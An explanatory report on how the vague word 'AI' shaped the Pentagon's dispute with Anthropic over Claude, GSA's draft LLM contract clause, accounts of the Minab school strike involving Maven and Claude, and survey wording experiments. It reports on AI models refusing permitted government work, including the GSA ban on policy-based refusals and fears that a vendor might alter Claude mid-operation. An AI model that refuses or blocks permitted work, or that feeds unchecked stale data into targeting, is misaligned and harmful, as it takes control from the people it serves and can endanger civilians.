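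The appeals court ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon could therefore continue removing Claude and excluding it from defence work.

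On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

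### One model or a class of weapons

Descriptions of Anthropic's prohibition varied. The contract referred to "lethal autonomous warfare", the Congressional Research Service to autonomous weapon systems, and Huamani to autonomous armed drones. The Pentagon can buy a drone, test it and classify it under Directive 3000.09, but "warfare" could also include software that runs in a data centre and selects targets for other people's weapons.

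The contract terms and the directive overlap less than the coverage suggested. If a drone's onboard vision network identifies a tank and attacks it without human approval, the directive applies, but Anthropic's terms don't, because Claude isn't involved. If Claude reads intercepted messages and proposes fifty targets, an officer approves each one, and guided missiles destroy them, the missiles are semi-autonomous at most, so the directive doesn't require the special review. Anthropic's prohibition probably doesn't apply either, because a person made every decision. Both sets of limits would matter only if Claude chose the targets and sent weapons against them. Of the projects in the January memo, Agent Network comes closest to that.

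A victory for Anthropic would not have kept autonomous weapons out of the American arsenal. The Pentagon could still have built them with another company's model, or with no language model at all, as Israel did with the Harpy. Anyone who followed the dispute as a decision for or against killer robots mistook a question about one company's model for a question about autonomous weapons in general.

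The two parties themselves were mostly not confused, since both knew they were talking about Claude. Amodei's argument was explicitly about the reliability of frontier models at the time, and he did not rule out autonomous weapons in general. Katsas's reasoning was also about a particular kind of product, one whose maker can still change it after the sale. If Parnell's denial is taken at face value, neither side wanted Claude to run weapons without human involvement in the near future. They disagreed about who should have the power to decide that.

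The Pentagon has a reasonable case for insisting on "any lawful use". A commander can't easily plan around software whose supplier may object to an operation halfway through, and elected governments, not companies, are supposed to decide how a country fights. But the phrase leaves only the law and the department's own policy as limits. The directive is policy, so a secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress or a supplier, while a contract term stays until both sides agree to change it. That gave Anthropic a reason to want the restriction in the contract even if the directive already contained something similar, and the Pentagon a reason to keep it out. The ban on business unrelated to the military is much harder to justify on these grounds.

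The vague use of "AI" contributed to the dispute. By writing "AI services" in January, Hegseth turned a quarrel with a few model companies over their usage policies into a standard contract term for an undefined class of suppliers. The vague wording also made it easier to argue about autonomy in general than about whether a particular model was ready for a particular job. This affected the prohibition on surveillance most, because it has nothing to do with weapons and tended to be overlooked in arguments about them. Still, a perfect definition of AI would not have prevented the dispute, because a memo that said "large language models" would also have covered Anthropic.

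### The order to update the directive

In June 2026 President Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, as far as the law allows, with exceptions of up to a year.

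Unlike the January memo, NSPM-11 defines AI, using the 2020 federal definition. The rule against outside changes therefore covers even a simple statistical model that predicts when a truck's engine will fail, though it is plainly aimed at models that a vendor hosts and keeps revising. The Pentagon will need to approve those revisions quickly, because Hegseth also wants each new model in service within 30 days.

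The same memorandum required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, to keep up with "the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". This ties the weapons policy to AI more closely than the directive's own definitions do. The deadline had passed by the end of September, apparently without a public announcement of a new version.

Just Security's July article argues for clearer definitions within the existing framework. One problem it raises is the meaning of "specific target group", which a semi-autonomous weapon may attack. The directive gives examples such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones against such a formation, but the tanks scatter for cover in the twenty minutes before the drones arrive. If the drones hunt them down one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a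 person selected or are now selecting targets themselves. It is also unclear whether the commander is responsible if they then hit the wrong vehicles.

Another gap concerns AI outside the weapon. The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that take in data, plan, carry out actions in several steps, and propose courses of action to commanders. Just Security can't place these systems on the directive's scale, and suggests that autonomy may in future lie more in a network of connected systems than in any single weapon. In the example of Claude proposing fifty targets, an officer formally selects every target, but if he has ten seconds for each one, his approval may not involve much judgement.

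Both points seem right, but neither requires adding AI to the definition of an autonomous weapon. Adding it would raise the question of whether the Harpy's signal-matching counts as AI, and the answer would make no difference to the danger for people near the radar. The definition has lasted since 2012 because it describes what a weapon does. Software that recommends targets needs separate rules that also describe what it does, such as how much time and information a person must have before approving a strike. Those rules would apply equally to a language model and a simple formula that ranks targets by points.

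Some members of Congress want limits that the Pentagon can't revise alone. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Unlike a contract or a directive, a statute would define what "lawful" means for every supplier at once, which would settle part of the dispute with Anthropic.

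In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal Pentagon memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The defence act for 2027 is not yet law. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as printed by the House on 8 December, has sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on how much autonomy uncrewed ships must have. A separate section sets up a trial of data security tools for "artificial intelligence systems". Kelly's provision will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass a version that includes it and the president signs that version.

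## A federal contract clause that changed from "AI systems" to "large language models"

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for civilian agencies, was also rewriting its contract terms for AI in early 2026. On 6 March it released a draft clause, numbered 552.239-7001 and titled "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems". On 17 June it published a heavily revised draft, titled "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", which replaced the broad sense of "AI" with something close to the chatbot sense.

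The clause is meant for contracts that many agencies share, including the Federal Supply Schedules, through which agencies buy ordinary goods and services from approved companies. A contractor that broke the clause could lose the contract and have to pay to remove its system.

### The March draft

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) told contracting officers to use the clause in every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The draft didn't define that phrase, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) points out. It defined "AI System" only by referring to the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022.

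That act counts software as an AI system if it runs even partly on machine learning or another form of AI, whether it stands alone or is part of a larger system. It defines AI by the five-part list in section 238(g) of the 2019 defence law. It excludes any common commercial product with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor or a map navigation system.

The exclusion is sensible, since a spell-checker doesn't need a special contract, but it depends on how familiar a product is, not on how it works. A map app finds routes by searching through possible roads. A custom program that plans routes for an agency's inspectors may use the same method, but only the map app is exempt, which makes the exclusion an example of the AI effect in law. The word processor example also quickly became outdated. The act became law within a month of ChatGPT's release, when AI in a word processor mostly meant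 correcting grammar or suggesting the next word. A word processor can now contain an LLM that reads and rewrites whole documents.

The March draft defined AI broadly, but many of its duties make sense only for a chatbot. It counted "user prompts" and "system prompts" (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) as the government's data. The system had to answer users' questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty, and be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". It could not refuse requests because of its maker's policies. The draft even took a definition of an LLM from a July 2025 executive order against buying ideologically biased models, but it hardly used the term.

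Suppose a contractor has used a logistic regression for ten years to flag suspicious travel claims. The formula takes no prompts and can't express partisan views. Under the March draft, the contractor would still have had to disclose it within 30 days of winning the contract, make "commercial efforts" to keep it nonpartisan, and provide tools for the government to test it for truthfulness and ideological content. The draft also banned AI components developed by non-US entities. On a strict reading, that could have ruled out scikit-learn, a free library that many programmers use for this kind of formula, because the French research institute Inria did much of the work on it.

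The word "AI" seems to have caused the problem, because GSA wrote rules for chatbots and attached them to a definition that covers nearly all machine learning.

### What the June draft covers

The revised clause applies when an LLM will process government data. It defines an LLM as a generative model trained on vast, diverse data to answer users' prompts in natural language (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). It exempts LLMs embedded in common commercial products, with the word processor and map navigation system again as examples, and LLM functions "incidental to the primary purpose" of what the agency is buying.

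Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) presents both exceptions as new. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) is more accurate. It says only that the June draft "more expressly" includes the first exception, which the March draft had already adopted by referring to the 2022 act. The June draft did change that exception's effect by making it part of the trigger for the clause. In March, the exception narrowed the term "AI System" but not the undefined "capabilities" that triggered the clause, so a cautious official could still have put the clause into a contract for word processors.

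| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts in which an LLM will process government data |
| Covered system | Almost any software that uses AI | LLMs only |
| Common products with embedded AI | Excluded through the 2022 act | Excluded by name |
| Incidental use | No exception | Excluded, but "incidental" has no definition |
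| Government's licence | "Any lawful Government purpose" | The purposes and scope of work in the contract |
| Foreign AI components | Banned | Incidental ones allowed if they bring no security risk or foreign control |
| Refusals based on company policy | Banned | Banned |

The four test systems come out very differently under the two drafts, assuming that a contractor supplies each one to an agency:

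| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | AI system, as machine learning | Not covered |
| Face recognition | AI system | Not covered |
| Chess engine | Probably an AI system, since section 238(g) includes systems that plan | Not covered |
| Chatbot | AI system | Covered if it processes government data and neither exception applies |

The clause also no longer covers the fraud formula, so the formula's owner doesn't have to consider whether it is nonpartisan. This is a clear improvement for rules about truthfulness and ideology.

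### What the narrower wording may miss

The clause also contains duties that have little to do with chatbots and that an agency would want from any company handling sensitive records. Under both drafts, the government owns its data, and the contractor may not use it to improve products for other customers. The contractor must also keep the data apart from other customers' data, report security incidents within 72 hours and delete everything at the end of the contract.

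If an agency sent passport photographs to a face-matching company, the March draft would have barred the company from training its next model on them, but the June draft wouldn't apply because a face matcher produces no language. The June draft may also exclude a service that transcribes recorded interviews, since transcribing speech isn't answering a prompt. It may exclude a stand-alone image generator as well, although it covers an LLM that also makes pictures.

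The gap is clearest with scoring tools. Suppose two companies sell software that ranks applications for a housing grant. One has an LLM score each application from 1 to 100, while the other uses logistic regression. Both handle the same personal details and can rank the same family last, but the June draft covers only the first company. The March draft would have let the agency demand documents on either tool's known biases and performance. For a tool like this, those documents are more useful than an assurance that it is nonpartisan.

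The other data still has some protection. Privacy and security laws apply to it, and Crowell & Moring traces the ban on training to an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-22, which concerns AI purchases in general. An agency can also negotiate its own terms, but it no longer has a standard clause for that data, which matters most to a small office without a lawyer who knows what to ask for.

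The clause's new title refers to safeguarding data instead of systems. Venable suspects that this is partly rebranding, because many provisions still control the system itself. If the purpose really is to protect data, limiting the clause to LLMs is odd. GSA could have applied the data rules to any outside software that handles sensitive government records, and kept the truthfulness rules for LLMs.

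### Changes that had nothing to do with the definition

The March draft gave the government a licence to use a contractor's system for "any lawful Government purpose", much like the Pentagon's "any lawful use" order of January. An agency that bought a chatbot to draft benefits letters could have used it to analyse protesters' social media posts, if that was legal. The June draft limits the licence to the purposes and scope of work in the contract.

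This is a large concession, but it doesn't follow from the switch to LLMs. GSA could have narrowed the licence while still covering every AI system, or kept the old licence and applied it only to LLMs. Companies that sell chatbots gained nothing from the new definition, because both drafts cover their product, but they did benefit from other changes, including the narrower licence.

However, the limit may be hard to enforce. The June draft requires technical controls that stop the contractor's staff from seeing government data. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software companies, objects that these controls also prevent the contractor from checking whether the government is staying within the licence.

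The ban on refusals also survived. The model must not decline work because of its maker's "discretionary policies", though GSA adds that this doesn't require anyone to retrain it or alter its weights. A company can switch off a separate filter that blocks certain questions, but if it trained the model itself to decline them, the refusal is in the weights. *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) concludes that a contractor may have no way to make such a model answer. The June draft is closer to the Pentagon's position than the new licence suggests, because the contract still overrides the maker's usage policy, even though the agency can't use the chatbot outside the contract.

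GSA made other concessions that did not depend on the change of title. It replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for American models, protected trade secrets, and let contracting officers cap what a company pays for removal. It also stopped citing "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma.

For companies still covered, some duties became heavier. The March version let a contractor's staff look at government data when strictly necessary, provided they logged it. The June draft calls for automated processing "without human content review". It also requires 30 days' notice before a contractor adds or replaces a model, and divides suppliers into four roles, each with its own duties. Letson and colleagues say the new draft responds to industry's concerns and also creates new and more complex obligations.

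### The August comments

GSA asked whether the new scope had settled the complaints about breadth. Industry groups welcomed the new scope but did not think it had settled them. PSC, a trade group for government contractors, praised the narrower licence and asked for a clearer scope, according to its own summary (PSC, 2026). By then, commenters were mostly arguing about other words, such as "common", "incidental" and "processed".

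In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement worries that business software with a built-in AI assistant might not be exempt. The examples of a word processor and a map suggest consumer products, so a large accounting or personnel system might not count as "common". The coalition also objects to the word "embedded", because many products contain no model and instead send each request to another company's model over the internet. It argues that these products carry the same risk and should be exempt too.

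That argument could equally support a narrower exception. If a word processor sends an agency's documents to an outside LLM, the data face the risk that the clause is meant to control, no matter how common the word processor is.

The coalition's other main concern is the ordinary chatbot that a contractor's staff use to draft, summarise or write code. Ramsden and Loring call this "the sleeper issue", since a company that sells sensors may not realise that a clause about LLMs applies to it. The coalition wants an exemption whenever the agency isn't buying an AI product. It has a point about the practical burden. The clause tells contractors to stop people from viewing the model's output, which is impossible for a consultant whose job is to read it, and it might require a log of every use. But an employee who pastes confidential notes into a chatbot exposes them just as much under a contract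 for sensors as under one for AI. It would be better to rewrite those two duties for ordinary users than to exempt those users from the clause.

The Association for Competitive Technology fears the opposite result, in which the clause covers a small member company's specialised LLM for health or finance but not ChatGPT, which so many people use that it might qualify as a "common commercial product". This seems unlikely in practice, because the exception is for an LLM embedded in something else, and an official buying ChatGPT is plainly buying an LLM. But GSA hasn't defined "common", and a chat app technically contains a model. The association also asks what happens when a company adds an LLM to software an agency already uses and the feature gradually becomes central to it. The clause wouldn't have applied when the agency signed the contract, and the draft is unclear about whether it would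 apply later.

It recommends basing the clause on the amount and type of government data that will go into an LLM. This would handle the sensor company and the popular chatbot more sensibly than a test of what is common or incidental. If the clause were extended to other software, it would also cover the passport photographs again.

GSA appears to have replaced "AI" with "LLM" in at least one place where it should have kept the original term. The March draft required contractors to help agencies complete an "AI Impact Assessment", which another White House memo, M-25-21, requires. The June draft calls it an "LLM Impact Assessment", but the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement points out that the memo uses only "AI Impact Assessment". The law firm Venable still uses the broader term, explaining LLMs to its clients as "i.e., AI tools".

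The clause was still a draft when comments closed on 3 August. GSA's official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether the agency would use formal rulemaking or a deviation, a faster way to depart from the standard purchasing rules. Once GSA adopts the clause, companies on its Schedules will have 60 days to accept it.

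## The Minab school strike and the question of which AI was involved

On 28 February 2026, the day after the government told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Claude was still part of the Pentagon's targeting software. That morning US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. (Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.)

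People soon suspected AI, which for many meant Claude. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) traces this to reports that the military had used Claude in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon. Later reporting points to an old database entry that people failed to correct and then failed to check. It is still unclear whether software contributed to the mistake, and the answer depends on which software is meant.

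### An old record

The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the Pentagon's database of potential targets. According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), each location has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its information current. The agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters running the war. People briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times that the DIA's data still labelled the building as military and that officers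 at Central Command used it to create the target coordinates. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which paid more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation which found that an analyst noticed the change at the site in 2019 but logged it in a system not connected to the main database. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026), citing CNN, mentions a surveillance tool that detected the change, but its findings never reached the database either. These may be two accounts of the same episode.

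People had several chances to catch the error. Military lawyers review proposed targets, and a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves them. Because people chose the target, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons did not apply to the strike. Albergotti reports that reviewers also recheck targets in the last day or two before a strike, and can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images if something seems odd. It is unclear whether anyone asked. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that a legal review based on the DIA's old label would not have revealed that the label was wrong. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg findings, and no civilian harm official reviewed the site.

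The most damaging report, Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, describes alerts in critical databases warning that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts out of what two of his sources called "expediency".

### What Maven and Claude do

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to use computer vision to find militant hideouts in drone footage. The present Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, does much more. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) summarises how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes it. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It works out which unit is best placed to strike a target, and proposes weapons and a plan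 of attack. Officers can go from identifying a target to striking it by clicking on one screen. According to The Washington Post, Maven also suggested targets, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance during the planning for the war on Iran.

Claude was added to the system in late 2024, and accounts of its role vary. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents, and Maven takes in parts of the result. The New York Times reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Klare credits the combined system with producing target lists, but doesn't separate Claude's part from the rest.

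| Part | What kind of thing it is | How it could have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| DIA target record | A database entry, not AI | Supplied the wrong label |
| Warnings about old data | Possibly just a rule that compares dates | Reportedly worked, but commanders bypassed them |
| Computer vision | Machine learning | Could have shown the new walls, if anyone had run it and passed on the result |
| Maven's target suggestions, ranking and weapon matching | AI in the broad sense | Could have moved the wrong label quickly onto a strike list |
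| Claude | Large language model | Could have repeated the label in a summary, or left out the school |
| Officers and lawyers | People | Didn't verify the record |

Project Maven and Claude could have passed on the original error but could not have created it, because the label was out of date by 2016, before Maven existed and about eight years before Claude was added to it. Maven may have suggested the building for the opening day or ranked it highly, or it may only have displayed a target that Central Command had held on file for years. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that they would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. But planners also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and the newspaper could not establish whether the school was among them.

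The accusation against Claude has less evidence to support it. None of these accounts mentions an officer asking Claude what was known about the compound. If an officer had asked, and Claude's summary had omitted a school with its own website, that would have been a serious failure by a chatbot.

### Human error and the speed of the campaign

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They say AI currently helps mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed site that planners had selected in advance. Kevin T. Baker also blames human choices in his Guardian essay, *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. The newspaper cites a similar mistake made without a language model in 1999, when the CIA relied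 on outdated maps and the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at satellite imagery or a simple internet search could have prevented it. This argument is less convincing. Comparing images and searching the web are tasks for different software, and neither helps unless someone acts on the result. If The New Arab is right, a tool detected the change at Minab, but the missiles still hit the school.

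Others think AI may have contributed without originating the error. Just Security suggests that Maven, or a tool like it, may have "laundered" the old label into the strike plan by giving it a false look of careful analysis. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) considers Claude unlikely to have been the primary cause, but adds that planners choose which data such a platform uses and that the platform can flag old data. If planners gave it an outdated record and left the checks for old data off, they would have violated their legal duty to take feasible precautions. Neither "human error" nor "AI error" is a good description of that kind of human failure in setting up an AI system.

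US forces also moved quickly, striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planning had begun well before, so the reviews did not have to keep that pace, but checking a thousand records still takes people and time. According to Erfan, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale intelligence on Minab. Maven did not flag it. Such misplaced trust is usually called automation bias, a tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it, though here the staff would have been relying on the absence of a warning.

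This seems to conflict with CNN's report that warnings existed and commanders ignored them. Both can be true if the warnings were in the target database or the software used to develop targets, while the staff were looking at Maven. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. After the strike, it added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Erfan treats this as a fix for the gap that led to the strike. The addition suggests that Maven had no adequate check of this kind in February, but it doesn't show that Palantir caused the strike.

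The argument about speed seems right, but it doesn't excuse the commanders. A school building doesn't move, and the US and Israel chose when to start the war, so nothing about this target required a decision in minutes. Maven made the pace possible, and people decided to use it that way. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that civilian deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions. He said that AI which merely copies current military tasks can speed up such errors, and that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

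### How two incident databases recorded the strike

Researchers and journalists use incident databases to count the harms AI has done. The title of *Incident 1492* in the AI Incident Database cautiously describes a "purportedly AI-enabled" system as "reportedly implicated", though nobody disputes that Maven uses AI. The description mentions outdated target data and presents Maven, "reportedly integrated" with Claude, as part of the campaign's targeting workflow, but it does not claim that either system selected the school.

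The entry's data fields omit this caution. A machine classifier filled in "AI" as the main cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. The entry is based on only two reports, Baker's essay and the Washington Post article in which the former official warns against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved. Neither supports the classification, but anyone who counts incidents by cause will count Minab as a failure of AI.

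The OECD, whose definition of AI the European Union largely adopted, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news reports. The summary in its entry *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* makes a much bolder claim: "a US military AI system, reportedly Claude, caused a fatal targeting error". The word "reportedly" applies only to the system's name, so the summary states as fact that an AI system caused the error.

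The same entry rates the event as a "hazard", the monitor's term for a harm that could plausibly happen but hasn't. According to the entry's explanation, "no direct harm or incident has occurred", but the entry also lists children among those affected and death as the type of harm. The software apparently took its summary from one article and its rating from another, because both were about Claude and the military. The entry groups several Italian articles from 18 and 19 March, most of them about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon or other debates about AI firms and weapons. The entry's explanation is identical to the one for an article about Anthropic's lawsuit. A different article, which the monitor rates separately as an "incident", describes Claude's use in a fatal targeting error.

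According to a disclaimer at the top, the information "should not be reported as representing the official views of the OECD", and the summary and explanation are both labelled "AI generated". So it would be wrong to write that the OECD found Claude responsible. The disclaimer is fair, but it doesn't make the data any better for counting incidents.

A second OECD entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack*, rates the strike as an incident. It describes Claude as "reportedly involved" and notes that how the military used it is uncertain, but treats involvement as enough for that rating. By that standard, any strike in the campaign that killed civilians could qualify, since Maven supported the campaign as a whole. The monitor has therefore recorded the same deaths as a harm in one entry and only as a risk in the other.

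### What the word "AI" hid

If "AI" means Claude, the evidence so far suggests that AI did not choose the school. But Maven's suggestions and rankings are also AI in the broad sense, and nobody has shown publicly that they played no part. Albergotti's headline, "Humans — not AI", still seems to imply that none of the software involved was responsible.

In two accounts of the strike, the word "AI" draws attention away from whoever should have updated the record and whoever overrode the warnings. Erfan's headline has the Pentagon blaming AI for the strike, but his article lists three failures, two of which are outdated intelligence and staffing cuts. Klare calls AI's role "unclear", but then writes in his account of the preliminary assessment that the school was on "an AI-generated target list". That would settle part of the question, but the New York Times report on the preliminary findings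 does not describe such a list.

More than 120 House Democrats asked a better question in a letter of 12 March, quoted by Air Force Times. They asked whether the military had used AI, "including the use of the Maven Smart System", to identify the school as a target. Because the question names Maven, the Pentagon can't answer it by talking only about Claude. But the Pentagon could still truthfully say no if the DIA had identified the site years earlier, even if Maven had later moved it to the top of the list.

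Secrecy is now a bigger obstacle than vocabulary. The New York Times reports that investigators considered whether AI models or "data crunching programs" were at fault, so their report may explain what each part did. Cohen reports that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a version in April and that Central Command has held it since. As of early July, nobody had ordered the DIA's usual full review of the imagery and other intelligence. One US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that review, but another of his sources thought both could have run at the same time.

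In June President Trump said he didn't think the missile was American. In July more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded that the Pentagon release its findings within a week. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and on 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

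## Public opinion surveys: what people picture when asked about AI

After the Minab strike, many people heard "AI" and thought of Claude. Pollsters face the same problem when they ask whether the public trusts AI or wants it regulated, because each respondent answers about whatever the word brings to mind. One may be thinking of ChatGPT, another of a self-driving car and a third of a robot from a film, but pollsters add up the answers as if they were all about the same thing.

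Researchers who study polls know about this. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the survey literature, call AI a "fast-moving and shape-shifting topic". They draw on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 2014 to 2023. Most of the public opinion questions in it ask about AI in general, and many surveys assume that respondents are familiar with AI without checking. (Surveys that ask businesses whether they use AI have a related problem.)

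The word "AI" could distort a poll in two ways. People might rate a system worse because it is called "AI". They might also picture different systems when they hear the word, depending on the person or the year. Experimenters can test for the first effect by changing only the system's name, and several had done so before ChatGPT came out.

### One system under several names

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports the most detailed experiments. The first study had 397 participants, mostly British, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person saw one of ten terms, with no description of any system, and rated it on six properties on scales from 1 to 5.

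| Term | Familiar | Complex | Human-like | Capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.98 | 3.76 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| Machine learning | 2.79 | 3.79 | 2.09 | 3.69 |
| Algorithm | 3.26 | 3.66 | 1.97 | 3.74 |
| Computer program | 3.80 | 3.51 | 1.76 | 4.10 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 2.29 | 3.68 | 1.93 | 3.44 |

A lender could truthfully use any of these names for the credit score, one of the four test systems. Calling it AI will lead people to expect something more capable and more human-like than calling it a statistical model. The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in perceived familiarity, 18% in perceived capability, 14% in perceived human-likeness and 11% in perceived complexity. People who saw the same term still disagreed a great deal about most properties.

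The same participants then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term used for the system made no significant difference. The largest gap between "artificial intelligence" and any other term was 0.14 points on a five-point scale, while the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated tasks was about 1.8 points. Langer and colleagues suggest that, when comparing the system directly with a human, participants may have understood every term as simply "not a human".

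In their other study, 622 people each read one version of a story about a decision at work, then rated how fair the decision was and how far they trusted it, from 1 to 7. In some versions, a system evaluates an employee called Chris by analysing the content and tone of his calls with customers. In others, it assigns Chris to check a part of a factory's machinery, based on records of which parts have broken before. The system was called an "algorithm", an "automated system", "artificial intelligence", a "computer program", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model", and in some versions a human manager made the decision instead.

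For evaluating Chris's calls, "artificial intelligence" scored lowest. Its average for fairness was 3.00, against 4.05 for "sophisticated statistical model" and 5.80 for the manager. For trust, the averages were 2.48, 3.67 and 4.61. The gap between "artificial intelligence" and "sophisticated statistical model" is about two-thirds of a standard deviation for fairness and nearly a whole one for trust, which is large for a change of wording. But "computer program" scored only 3.15 for fairness, which was not significantly different from "artificial intelligence". The gap seems to exist more because people liked the statistical model unusually well than because they disliked AI in particular.

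For assigning factory work, the order reversed. "Sophisticated statistical model" had the lowest scores for both fairness and trust, although all six terms were within 0.35 points of each other on fairness. A seven-item measure of whether the procedure was just showed no effect of wording in either story. The task mattered far more than the term. The fairness score for "artificial intelligence" was 2.6 points higher when it assigned Chris's work than when it evaluated him, about two and a half times the largest difference between terms for the same task.

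Langer and colleagues also argue that wording can determine whether a study replicates. They took the two stories from an earlier experiment by Lee, which found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an "algorithm" for assigning work. Langer and colleagues also found no significant difference when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but with the other four terms people trusted it significantly less than the manager. One of those four terms was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so something other than wording must have contributed to the different result, which weakens their argument.

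The 2020 French study *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, by Ragot, Martin and Michaud-Redon, collected words that 705 people connected with AI, then tested how such words affected the anxiety of 552 people. Wording made a difference, and people viewed "computers" more favourably than "robots" or "new technologies". This fits the British results, in which "computer" was the most familiar of the ten terms and the least human-like.

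### "AI" and "machine learning" in American institutions

While these experiments asked about a system, Collins and Jones (2023) asked about the people who use one in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*. Between July 2020 and April 2021 they collected 18,758 responses from Americans, with a separate random sample for each wording. In a typical question, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the people in charge of companies "that use Artificial Intelligence systems" to do what is best for society. Other versions replaced AI with another tool or mentioned no tool at all.

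| Tool mentioned | Trust in companies | Trust in police precincts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.76 | 4.53 |
| Artificial intelligence systems | 3.34 | 3.73 |
| Machine learning algorithms | 3.47 | 3.98 |
| Smartphone apps | 3.53 | 4.32 |
| Implicit bias training | 3.29 | 4.02 |
| Mindfulness training | 3.90 | 4.50 |

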